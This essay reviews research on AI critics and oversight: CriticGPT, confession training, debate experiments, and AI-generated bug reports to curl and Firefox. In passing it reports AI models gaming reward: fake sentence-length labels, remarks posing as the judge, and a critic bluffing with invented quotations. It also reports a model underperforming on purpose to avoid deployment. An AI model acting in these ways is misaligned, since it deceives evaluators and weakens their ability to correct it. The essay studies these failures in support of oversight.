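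Later evidence counts against the assumption. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to recognise programs with planted bugs, then looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest model was most confidently wrong. Critics still named the bug in about 54% of those cases. The recognition score is therefore not an upper limit on what a model can find, and a small gap might only mean that both methods missed the same flaws. The team left the gap to future research.

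### A critic for code

McAleese and colleagues, a team at OpenAI that included Leike, wanted AI critics for the kind of code ChatGPT writes for users. They paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. The contractors explained each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. The contractors also ran an existing AI critic on the altered code and tried to make sure it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

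The team then trained a new critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF. RLHF depends on fallible raters, which is the reason for wanting a critic, but planting a bug makes the raters more reliable. When contractors compared critiques of unaltered code, they often disagreed about which was better, because they had trouble verifying obscure claims and noticing what a critique had left out. With a planted bug, they could check whether the critique mentioned it. Critics that the team trained only on unaltered code did much worse. A rater could still fall for an invented problem elsewhere in the program, so planted bugs only partly address Filan's concern about critiques that merely sound good.

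OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each task and could run the code. On naturally occurring errors, contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human's in 63% of comparisons. The paper also gives a figure of 63% for a comparison between CriticGPT and ChatGPT. An earlier rater had already noticed the natural errors, so they were easier to find than the planted ones. A preferred critique can also contain false claims.

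In one example, a program is supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir", so it checks whether the file's location begins with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get past the check with a similarly named folder, which anyone can confirm using "/safedir2". The same critique warned that opening files only for reading might create vulnerabilities, which greatly exaggerates the danger of a harmless choice.

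The researchers also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. Most of these did not involve code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases said the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree.

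The 24% comes only from answers that the critic had singled out, while the 6% isn't limited to such answers, so the two figures don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. Some reviewers may also have accepted incorrect criticisms. Still, the critic led people to hundreds of apparent errors in data that OpenAI had been using to train ChatGPT.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

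A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug but also to invent one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control this tradeoff. It generated 28 critiques of each answer, scored them with the reward model and added a bonus for every passage a critique objected to. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which missed fewer serious problems but contained more false or petty complaints. The researchers didn't know which bonus size would be best for training, since finding out would have meant running the whole process separately for each one.

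Having people edit CriticGPT's critiques also reduced false complaints. Some reviewers started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted some, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques covered serious problems about as fully as CriticGPT's own and more fully than those by unaided reviewers. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than those by unaided reviewers.

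So the people helped mainly by removing bad criticism, which fits the idea that one alleged flaw is easier to check than a whole program. They didn't remove all of it, since the teams still reported more false problems than people working alone. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's (63%).

Help from an early AI critic made no significant difference when people had to choose the correct answer. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, without running the code. The researchers suspected that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many attempts to get a solution to each problem but gave people only one critique per solution. As in the earlier comparison of summaries,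 people with AI critiques did not measurably improve at choosing the better answer, although they found more flaws in other tests.

### Helping raters with evidence

Critiques are one form of what Google DeepMind calls rater assistance. The company's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) examined which parts of an AI's output help people and which mislead them. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models, with no planted flaws, and took the verdicts of high-quality raters as the answer key, so its design is closer to sandwiching.

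Their AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for online participants working alone. It also estimated its confidence in each verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of participants was right on 71.3%. Giving people just these sentences, and accepting the AI's verdict on the others, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

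The researchers then gave participants different parts of the AI's output on the difficult sentences. Search results with quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Most versions with the AI's reasoning or verdict produced no significant gain:

| What participants saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
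| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing people only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Showing opposing arguments for "accurate" and "inaccurate" avoided this overreliance but didn't help people. With evidence alone, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%.

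These results suggest that material people can check helps them more than conclusions they have to take on trust, whether those conclusions are warnings or approvals. But the advantage disappeared in a later round, when the participants had more practice and got 82.7% of sentences right without help, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, and the full output with confidence scores lowered it. Dividing the work between people and AI may also be less effective elsewhere. Across the broader set of tasks Xu and colleagues tested in 2026, combining human and AI judgements added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

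### Training a model to confess

The AI that did the work may have information that no outside critic can see, such as whether it took a shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to obtain this information. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a question, the researchers ask it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, reports whether it followed them, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and an admission of cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

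In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the false negative rate was 4.4%. OpenAI defines this as the probability that the model misbehaves and then doesn't confess, so it appears to be a share of all responses. If the model misbehaved in 40% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess in 11% of those responses.

In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. An AI judge that was bad at counting scored both the letter and the model's confession of any failures. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The confessions, however, became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

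In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the difference by arguing, much as Filan hoped, that one admitted fault is easier to verify than a whole answer. They describe a hard programming task on which the model has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the reward model, so cheating earns more reward for the answer. A false denial in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can instead show exactly how it cheated. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a denial.

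The argument is weaker for faults that are hard to explain. If a judge would notice a subtle fault only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest account of it 10% of the time, the model would get more reward by leaving it out, and could do so while still confessing to a few small mistakes. When a model reports no faults, checking its report is as hard as checking the answer. OpenAI says that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion rather than deception, but the researchers knew what to look for in those tests.

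In a later comparison by Barak and colleagues, the model's confessions were mostly accurate even before training when it had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to admit it, so the gain was mainly in recall. Training had the opposite effect in one test, which told the model that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The model sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, and after training it often admitted the wrong answers without saying that it had been trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but not to problems they never thought to ask about.

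Confession training adjusts the same model that produces the answers, so it could change them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an add-on to report honestly on the main model's work. The add-on is switched off while the main model answers, so training it can't change those answers.

### What recent critics find and miss

By late 2025 OpenAI was using AI to review its own engineers' code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They calculate a comment's value as the chance that it is right times the trouble it saves, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the trouble a false alarm causes.

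In a made-up example, a comment about a serious bug might save 60 minutes if it is right, take 5 minutes to check, and waste another 10 if it is wrong. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a small bug that saves only 10 minutes would need a 75% chance. An AI reviewer should therefore raise doubtful warnings about serious problems but not about minor ones, so its precision partly reflects which warnings its designers consider worth raising.

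For checks during training, Trębacz and colleagues have the opposite priority and prefer false alarms to missed mistakes. They also found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run programs than when it saw only the proposed change. But with less computing time, its ability to find known problems fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

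In tests from 2026, AI critics' objections are still usually justified, but the work they let pass is often flawed. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, in which one request was sound and the other contained a planted false premise. The models objected to 0.55% of the sound requests and 49.45% of the flawed ones. About 99% of their objections were therefore justified, but only 66% of the requests they let pass were sound. These percentages depend on half of the requests being flawed. If only 5% were flawed, about 83% of objections would be justified, and about 97% of the requests the models let pass would be sound.

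The trade-off between missed errors and false alarms gets harder when flaws are subtler. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) plants wrong citations in legal documents. Models caught nearly all the easy ones. The hardest ones name the right case but point to the wrong place in it, and models caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of these in court opinions and between 51.5% and 82.7% in lawyers' briefs. Models that caught more wrong citations also tended to object to more correct ones, and none combined a high detection rate with few false alarms. More capable models weren't always better critics, as Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on the hardest citations than two of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models.

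A warning's reliability also depends on the kind of flaw it alleges. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) examines AI reviews of requirements, the statements that tell engineers what a system must do. The models' complaints that a requirement was incorrect were all valid. Median precision was 0.33 for complaints that a requirement was incomplete, with enormous variation between runs, and 0.29 for complaints that it combined several demands. Every complaint that a requirement was unnecessary was wrong. The low score for incompleteness fits the earlier point that claims about something missing are hard to confirm. The other low scores may partly reflect disagreements about style, since people can reasonably differ over whether a requirement contains one demand or two.

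Such disagreements can make critics look worse than they are. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), an AI system listed limitations of scientific papers, and the researchers examined 100 that didn't match the answer key. Strict scoring would have counted all 100 as false alarms, but only 13 were factually wrong. Another 67 were reasonable points that the key had left out or described more broadly, and 20 repeated limitations that the papers had already acknowledged.

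## Experiments that set praise against criticism

Criticism that is easy to check helps people only if they check it. A recent experiment gave people wrong verdicts, some too harsh and some too generous, and measured how much of each kind of error persisted.

### Marks that were too harsh or too generous

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran the experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four of the answers were right, so the work deserved 8 and the suggested mark was three points too harsh. For the others, only one answer was right, so the work deserved 2 and the mark was three points too generous. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and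 told the rest that an algorithm had. The teachers then gave their own marks. On average, those marks were this many points away from the deserved one:

| Suggested mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Three points too generous | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the algorithm label increased error by 22% (0.30 points), after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label had no significant effect, but that estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error includes an increase as large as the one for harsh marks. When the researchers analysed all the teachers together, however, the label's effect did differ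 significantly between harsh and generous marks.

These teachers therefore deferred to an algorithm more when it was unfairly critical, which is the opposite of what Filan's hope requires. The comparison between the rows of the table fits the hope better. Whichever label they saw, teachers ended up closer to the deserved mark after a harsh suggestion than after a generous one, so more of the false praise remained in their final marks.

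But the rows also differ in the mark a teacher had to give to correct the suggestion. Correcting the generous mark meant giving a student 2 out of 10, which many teachers may be reluctant to do regardless of the suggestion. They gave about 6.6 on average on the exercises they marked at the start of the study. Every group saw a suggested mark of 5, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that suggestion from the teachers' own generosity.

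Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, and they rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both situations.

The suggested marks came without reasons, so the experiment measured how strongly a bare verdict influences people. It doesn't show whether a good argument would have made the harsh mark harder to overturn, or whether a bad one would have revealed that it was wrong. The teachers could work out the deserved mark by counting the right answers and doubling the number, yet on average between 46% and 64% of the original three-point error remained. They also had little incentive to be careful, since the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey.

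### Correct answers that AI critics reject

An AI critic that rejects a correct answer makes the same kind of mistake as the harsh marker. Two studies from September 2026 tested how AI critics treat correct answers. In both, the critics reviewed other models' work, so the results show how often the warnings were right but not how people would have responded to them.

For Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same solutions without knowing the correct answers. One was the Gemini model itself, another was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the last was Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model that could solve almost none of the problems. Tanveer's counts make it possible to compare warnings with approvals:

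| Reviewer | Warnings that were right | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, reviewing its own work | 41 of 59 (69%) | 34 of 41 (83%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 28 (96%) | 51 of 72 (71%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 2 | 52 of 98 (53%) |

On the same set of solutions, Gemini's approvals were right more often than its warnings, but the reverse was true for gpt-oss-20b. Most of this difference comes from how readily each model objected. Gemini rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers and missed only 7 of the 48 wrong ones, while gpt-oss-20b rejected a single correct answer and missed 21 wrong ones.

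Tanveer's figures count 16 empty or unreadable reviews from gpt-oss-20b as approvals. To save space, Tanveer also showed all the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions, which may have led them to object to steps they couldn't see.

After each rejection, the Gemini model read the critique and could revise its answer once. When its own review had rejected a correct answer, it kept the answer in 15 cases and changed it to a wrong one in 3. These false alarms did little damage because the model usually kept its answer. A model that changed its answer after every rejection would have lost many more correct answers.

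A true warning didn't always lead to a correct answer either. Gemini's own review caught 41 wrong answers, of which Gemini corrected 9, replaced 23 with a different wrong answer and left 9 unchanged. Self-review raised the number of correct answers from 52 to 58, a gain that could be due to chance. The other model's reviews raised it to 64, which is significantly better than 52 but not significantly better than 58.

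The critic in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) at first seems far quicker to find fault. A small model wrote solutions to difficult geometry problems, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the reasoning followed from the given facts, without knowing whether the final answer was right. GPT-5.4 refuted 181 of 195 solutions that had reached the correct answer.

The critic was judging the reasoning, and a small model can reach the right number by inventing a fact or misusing a theorem, so the result doesn't mean that 93% of correct solutions drew a false alarm. Human reviewers agreed with the critic on all 20 verdicts they checked, although only eight of those were refutations. Yue and Qu add that about 12% of the refutations concerned details of the figure that the written description left open, so some of them may have been too strict.

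GPT-5.4 also refuted all 195 of the solutions with wrong answers that it examined. Its refutations may have been mostly correct about the reasoning, but they were nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. It endorsed only 12 solutions, all of which had the right answer, so its rare endorsements were more informative than its refutations for someone who needed only the final number.

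### One adviser or two

Another way to deal with a misleading adviser is debate, in which an opponent argues against it. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues unopposed for an answer that may be right or wrong. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. With debate, human judges answered correctly up to 88% of the time. The questions were about stories that the AIs could read and the judges couldn't, so a debater could expose a false claim by quoting the text.

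Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried the comparison on a subject where people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, talked with one or two copies of GPT-4o for three rounds, and judged the claims again. The AIs could consult and cite relevant sources. In consultancy, the AI argued for the wrong verdict about half the time.

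Debate raised the share of correct judgements from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The consultancy average conceals a large difference between consultants who argued for the truth and those who argued against it, which it is possible to work out from the published breakdown:

| Who gave advice | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for the right verdict | 62% | 84% |
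| One AI arguing for the wrong verdict | 61% | 37% |
| Two AIs arguing for opposite verdicts | 63% | 70% |

People who debated with two AIs did much better than those with a dishonest consultant and much worse than those with an honest one. Debate is therefore worth using when nobody knows whether the adviser is honest, though it leads to worse results if the adviser would have told the truth anyway.

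The second AI in debate helped mainly by stopping people who were already right from giving in to a false objection. Among people who started out right but had little confidence, 41% switched to the wrong verdict after consultancy and 12% after debate. Among those who started out right and very confident, the figures were 27% and 13%. People who started out wrong were about equally likely to correct themselves in both arrangements.

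Debate's advantage over consultancy also varied with people's views. It was 15 percentage points among people with mainstream beliefs, but only about 5 among sceptics, which could be chance. Averages over both groups may not predict how well debate would work with a different audience.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects. In one debate, the AIs disagreed about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or had only supported early research. Each participant judged one question before and after reading the AIs' arguments. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a reliable change.

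The two groups started ten points apart, so the gain of 16 points exaggerates how much better debate was. The debate group had more mistakes to correct, and a group that happens to score unusually low at first tends to score somewhat higher the second time. The final scores differ by only nine points. The percentages suggest groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, and with so few people, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The result is stronger evidence that debate improves on people's first guesses than that it beats consultancy, though it points in the same direction as the larger COVID-19 study.

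Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, with mixed results. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. The stronger models could probably answer most of the questions correctly without the debates, so arguments could do little to improve their accuracy. In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, AI judges did at least as well as people after debate.

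In both studies, one debater always argued for the correct answer. This is more favourable than real oversight, where both AIs may share the same mistaken belief. The researchers also assigned each AI a position, so every debater praised one answer and criticised the other. This makes it hard to say how much the criticism alone contributed.

### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) have one AI, the proposer, answer a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic reads the answer, decides whether it is right and gives reasons. A weaker AI then judges whether the answer is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, so comparing the two versions shows what honest criticism adds to honest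 explanation.

Elasky and colleagues let the judge see the whole problem and the whole answer, which removed any benefit from fetching evidence. They note that in earlier work debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves, which suggests that part of the advantage came from fetching evidence rather than from better checking.

They tried five pairings of a stronger model, which acted as both proposer and critic, with a weaker judge. They scored the judges in a way that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones (macro-F1), so a judge that approves everything does badly. They also read samples of the judges' written reasoning to see how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had checked the answer for itself:

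| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
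| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge was already better on its own.

In the three pairings that improved, the false approval rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the false rejection rate stayed roughly the same. When the proposer defended its own answer, judges became more inclined to agree, whether or not the answer was right. A critic gave them a specific reason to disagree, such as an input on which a program fails. The critic also rarely invented objections to correct answers, and most of its mistakes were approvals of wrong ones. Developers would want this pattern in training, where false approvals usually do more damage. Opus 4.5, however, started out rejecting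 too many correct answers, and the biggest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later exchanges between proposer and critic, the judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Replacing the critic with a second AI that defended its own answer didn't produce the same benefit, at least in programming. For a single verdict, one independent critique may work as well as a debate and takes less computation.

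### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims.

A critic needs to be better at evaluating answers than the judge it is helping. Leike's principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it doesn't guarantee this. The principle held in all five pairings. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems themselves, but as critics they judged 76% to 91% of the answers correctly. In two pairings the critic still didn't help, because the judge was already about as good without it.

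A judge can work through the failing input that a critic names, or it can just accept that the critic found a fault. In the two pairings that didn't improve, judges did much less checking of their own when they had a critic, and relied more on the critic's opinion. The gpt-oss judge worked through the answer in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one.

The two conditions failed together in the same two pairings, which also had the least capable models, so five pairings can't show how much each condition matters. It is also unclear whether the other judges were really checking. Their scores came within three points of the critic's own score, which could result from careful checking or from copying. If a critic is right 85% of the time, a judge that always repeats its verdict will be too.

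In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked at what happens when the critic is wrong. In the larger Qwen pair, one of the successes, the judge was correct in 88% of cases when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because questions that fool a strong critic are also hard for the judge. But Elasky and colleagues now think the judge was "likely just rubber stamping". The judge had appeared to do its own checking in 98% of the reviewed verdicts, but those verdicts were all correct, so the reviews couldn't show how it behaved when it was wrong.

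The update also added mathematics problems, bringing the total to eight pairings. Five of them improved with a critic. These gains don't depend on the unusual scoring method. After a reader objected that it might favour debate, Elasky and colleagues reported that ordinary accuracy also rose in all five, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

In mathematics, though, some of the gain came from undoing harm caused by the proposer's arguments. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 when it saw only the answer, 0.68 when the proposer also defended it, and 0.75 again in a full debate, so the critic only offset the effect of the defence. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, scored higher with the answer alone (0.63) than with a full debate (0.58). An evaluator who can choose might do well to ask for the work and one outside critique, without the author's defence.

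None of the critics in these experiments had an incentive to mislead the judge. One researcher who commented on the update said the set-up was more like a grader with extra help than a debate between opponents. A judge that copies its critic gets good results if the critic is honest, but if the critic has an incentive to mislead, the judge will reject whatever the critic argues against.

### Training critics to win

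The more an AI is trained to win debates, the more it matters whether arguing for the truth is the best way to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that an AI judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after models had practised debating against copies of themselves. Training AI consultants to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

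*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models and had them produce their own solutions. A Gemini model was trained to solve mathematics problems using verdicts from a fixed judge, a smaller Gemini model. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model also learned to write critiques, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

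Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting remarks written as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge approved more solutions even as fewer of them were correct. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy didn't collapse.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues rightly consider the stability more important, because on tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

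The critics turned out less well. In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers then limited critiques to 50 to 150 words, which solved that problem but left less room to explain a subtle error. They think that without such restrictions, a critic that exploits the judge is probably the normal outcome of this training.

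Even with the limit, critics often conceded early in training that a solution was right, but rarely did so later. Some of their objections were fair complaints about missing steps, but others were quibbles, such as whether the problem had specified what kind of number it wanted. One set of instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to argue against the solver. Critics ended up behaving the same way under both, because they earned rewards only for winning.

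When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic behaved worse. It bluffed by making up quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts. Elasky and colleagues found something different, but their critics had no reason to bluff, so there was less for a reply to correct.

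These invented objections resemble the "pseudo-critiques" that Filan worried about in 2023. A critic that has never trained against a particular judge may raise few false alarms because it has no practice at making them convincing. If so, its record doesn't predict how it would behave after being rewarded for persuading that judge.

Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to reward a critic. It learned to state whether a solution was correct with reasonable accuracy, but improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Perhaps the judge was too hard to persuade, or its verdicts were too erratic for the critic to learn from. Either way, a critic can recognise bad work and still be unable to convince a weaker evaluator that it is bad.

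False alarms can mislead the judge without preventing the solver from learning. Suppose a bluffing critic leads the judge to reject 60% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, only 60% of the rejections are deserved, which makes them a poor guide for anyone who has to act on them. But the judge still approves correct answers more often than wrong ones (40% against 10%), so training can still work. In one test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to mislead a weak judge. The judge's verdicts became worse, yet the solver's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. In another 2026 experiment, cited by both Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, solvers became more accurate while critics learned to exploit the judge.

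Debate could therefore be a good way to train an AI to solve problems but a bad way to train one to give warnings. Developers who wanted the trained critic to advise people about finished work would need to check separately whether its objections were true.

So far these training results come from AI judges and from mathematics, where problems have definite answers. People might see through some bluffs that fool a small model and fall for others. According to Carro and colleagues, theoretical work from 2026 shows that a dishonest debater can win if the judge makes systematic errors, and suggests using several judges whose errors differ.

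Carro and colleagues tried a version of this idea. Small groups of people read a debate and then voted, with confident votes counting for more, and their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of AI judges improved through discussion only when they included different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up their answer 16.5% of the time when it was right and 8.6% of the time when it was wrong. In mixed panels of seven, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

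## What happens when AI reviews work in practice

People who use AI reviewers in real work usually have no answer key, so whoever receives a warning has to check whether it is true. How hard that is depends on the field. A programmer can sometimes run a script and see the flaw within minutes. A mathematician may have to follow a long argument, and a radiologist needs more images and perhaps a tissue sample. A scientist who reads a criticism of a paper may find that an equally qualified colleague disagrees about it.

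### Bug reports, false and real

curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, and its library runs in an estimated thirty billion installations. A small team of maintainers looks after it. Until January 2026 they paid people who reported vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Many people sent in AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Sending one took almost no effort, but the maintainers had to investigate each of them.

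According to LWN, a news site about free software, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg first made people submitting reports declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning them didn't help much, because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and at the end of January the project stopped paying for reports.

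The reports soon improved. In spring 2026, they arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them involved AI (Stenberg, 2026, *Approaching zero bugs?*). But 15–16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before AI-written reports became a problem. Stenberg later put the share that described an ordinary bug at about 43%. The payments ended around the time AI tools got much better at finding bugs, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed to the improvement.

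Dozens of other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, but it isn't universal. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), which analyzes 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, cites Google's decision to pause vulnerability submissions for its open-source software on October 1. A news report linked that decision to a surge of AI spam. The paper also found that reports of bugs discovered by AI get less follow-up. Perhaps these bugs matter less, or perhaps maintainers have learned from the false reports to ignore true ones too.

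### What a working demonstration changes

In a guide for people who report vulnerabilities, Stenberg asks for a reproducer, ideally a script that the maintainers can run to trigger the flaw. A reproducer is a witness in the sense used earlier. The maintainers need one to confirm the flaw and later to test the repair, so if a report doesn't include one, they have to write it themselves. Writing one used to be among the harder parts of reporting a vulnerability, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two" with AI.

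In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recall asking older models such as GPT-4 to read code and list suspected vulnerabilities. The models raised too many false alarms for this to be practical on a large scale. The newer system lets the model write and run test cases, so it can discard suspected flaws that it can't reproduce. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* reports fewer than 15 false positives in total. Most arose because the AI had changed some condition to make the flaw appear, for instance by switching on a setting meant only for testing.

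Demonstrations also help when the warning comes from outside. In early 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* says that minimal test cases in the reports let the security team verify the bugs quickly. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla classed 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. The other 90 or so concerned crashes, logic errors and similar problems.

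On September 15, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanning service sent curl the most serious warning it received in 2026. The flaw could, in rare circumstances, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The report included a packaged environment in which anyone could reproduce the attack. Stenberg says the team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

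However, a demonstration proves only that a program does something unexpected, not that this matters. Anthropic's models reviewed curl's code twice in 2026 and reported what they considered vulnerabilities. The maintainers examined each claim:

| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos scan, May | Scanning service, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 4 |
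| **Total claimed** | **5** | **45** |

In November, 41 of the 45 warnings (91%) pointed to something that needed fixing, but only 5 (11%) were right that it was a vulnerability. Their precision therefore depends on whether one counts all real problems or only vulnerabilities. The second figure is lower partly because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability. One warning had the problem backwards, and its proposed repair would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

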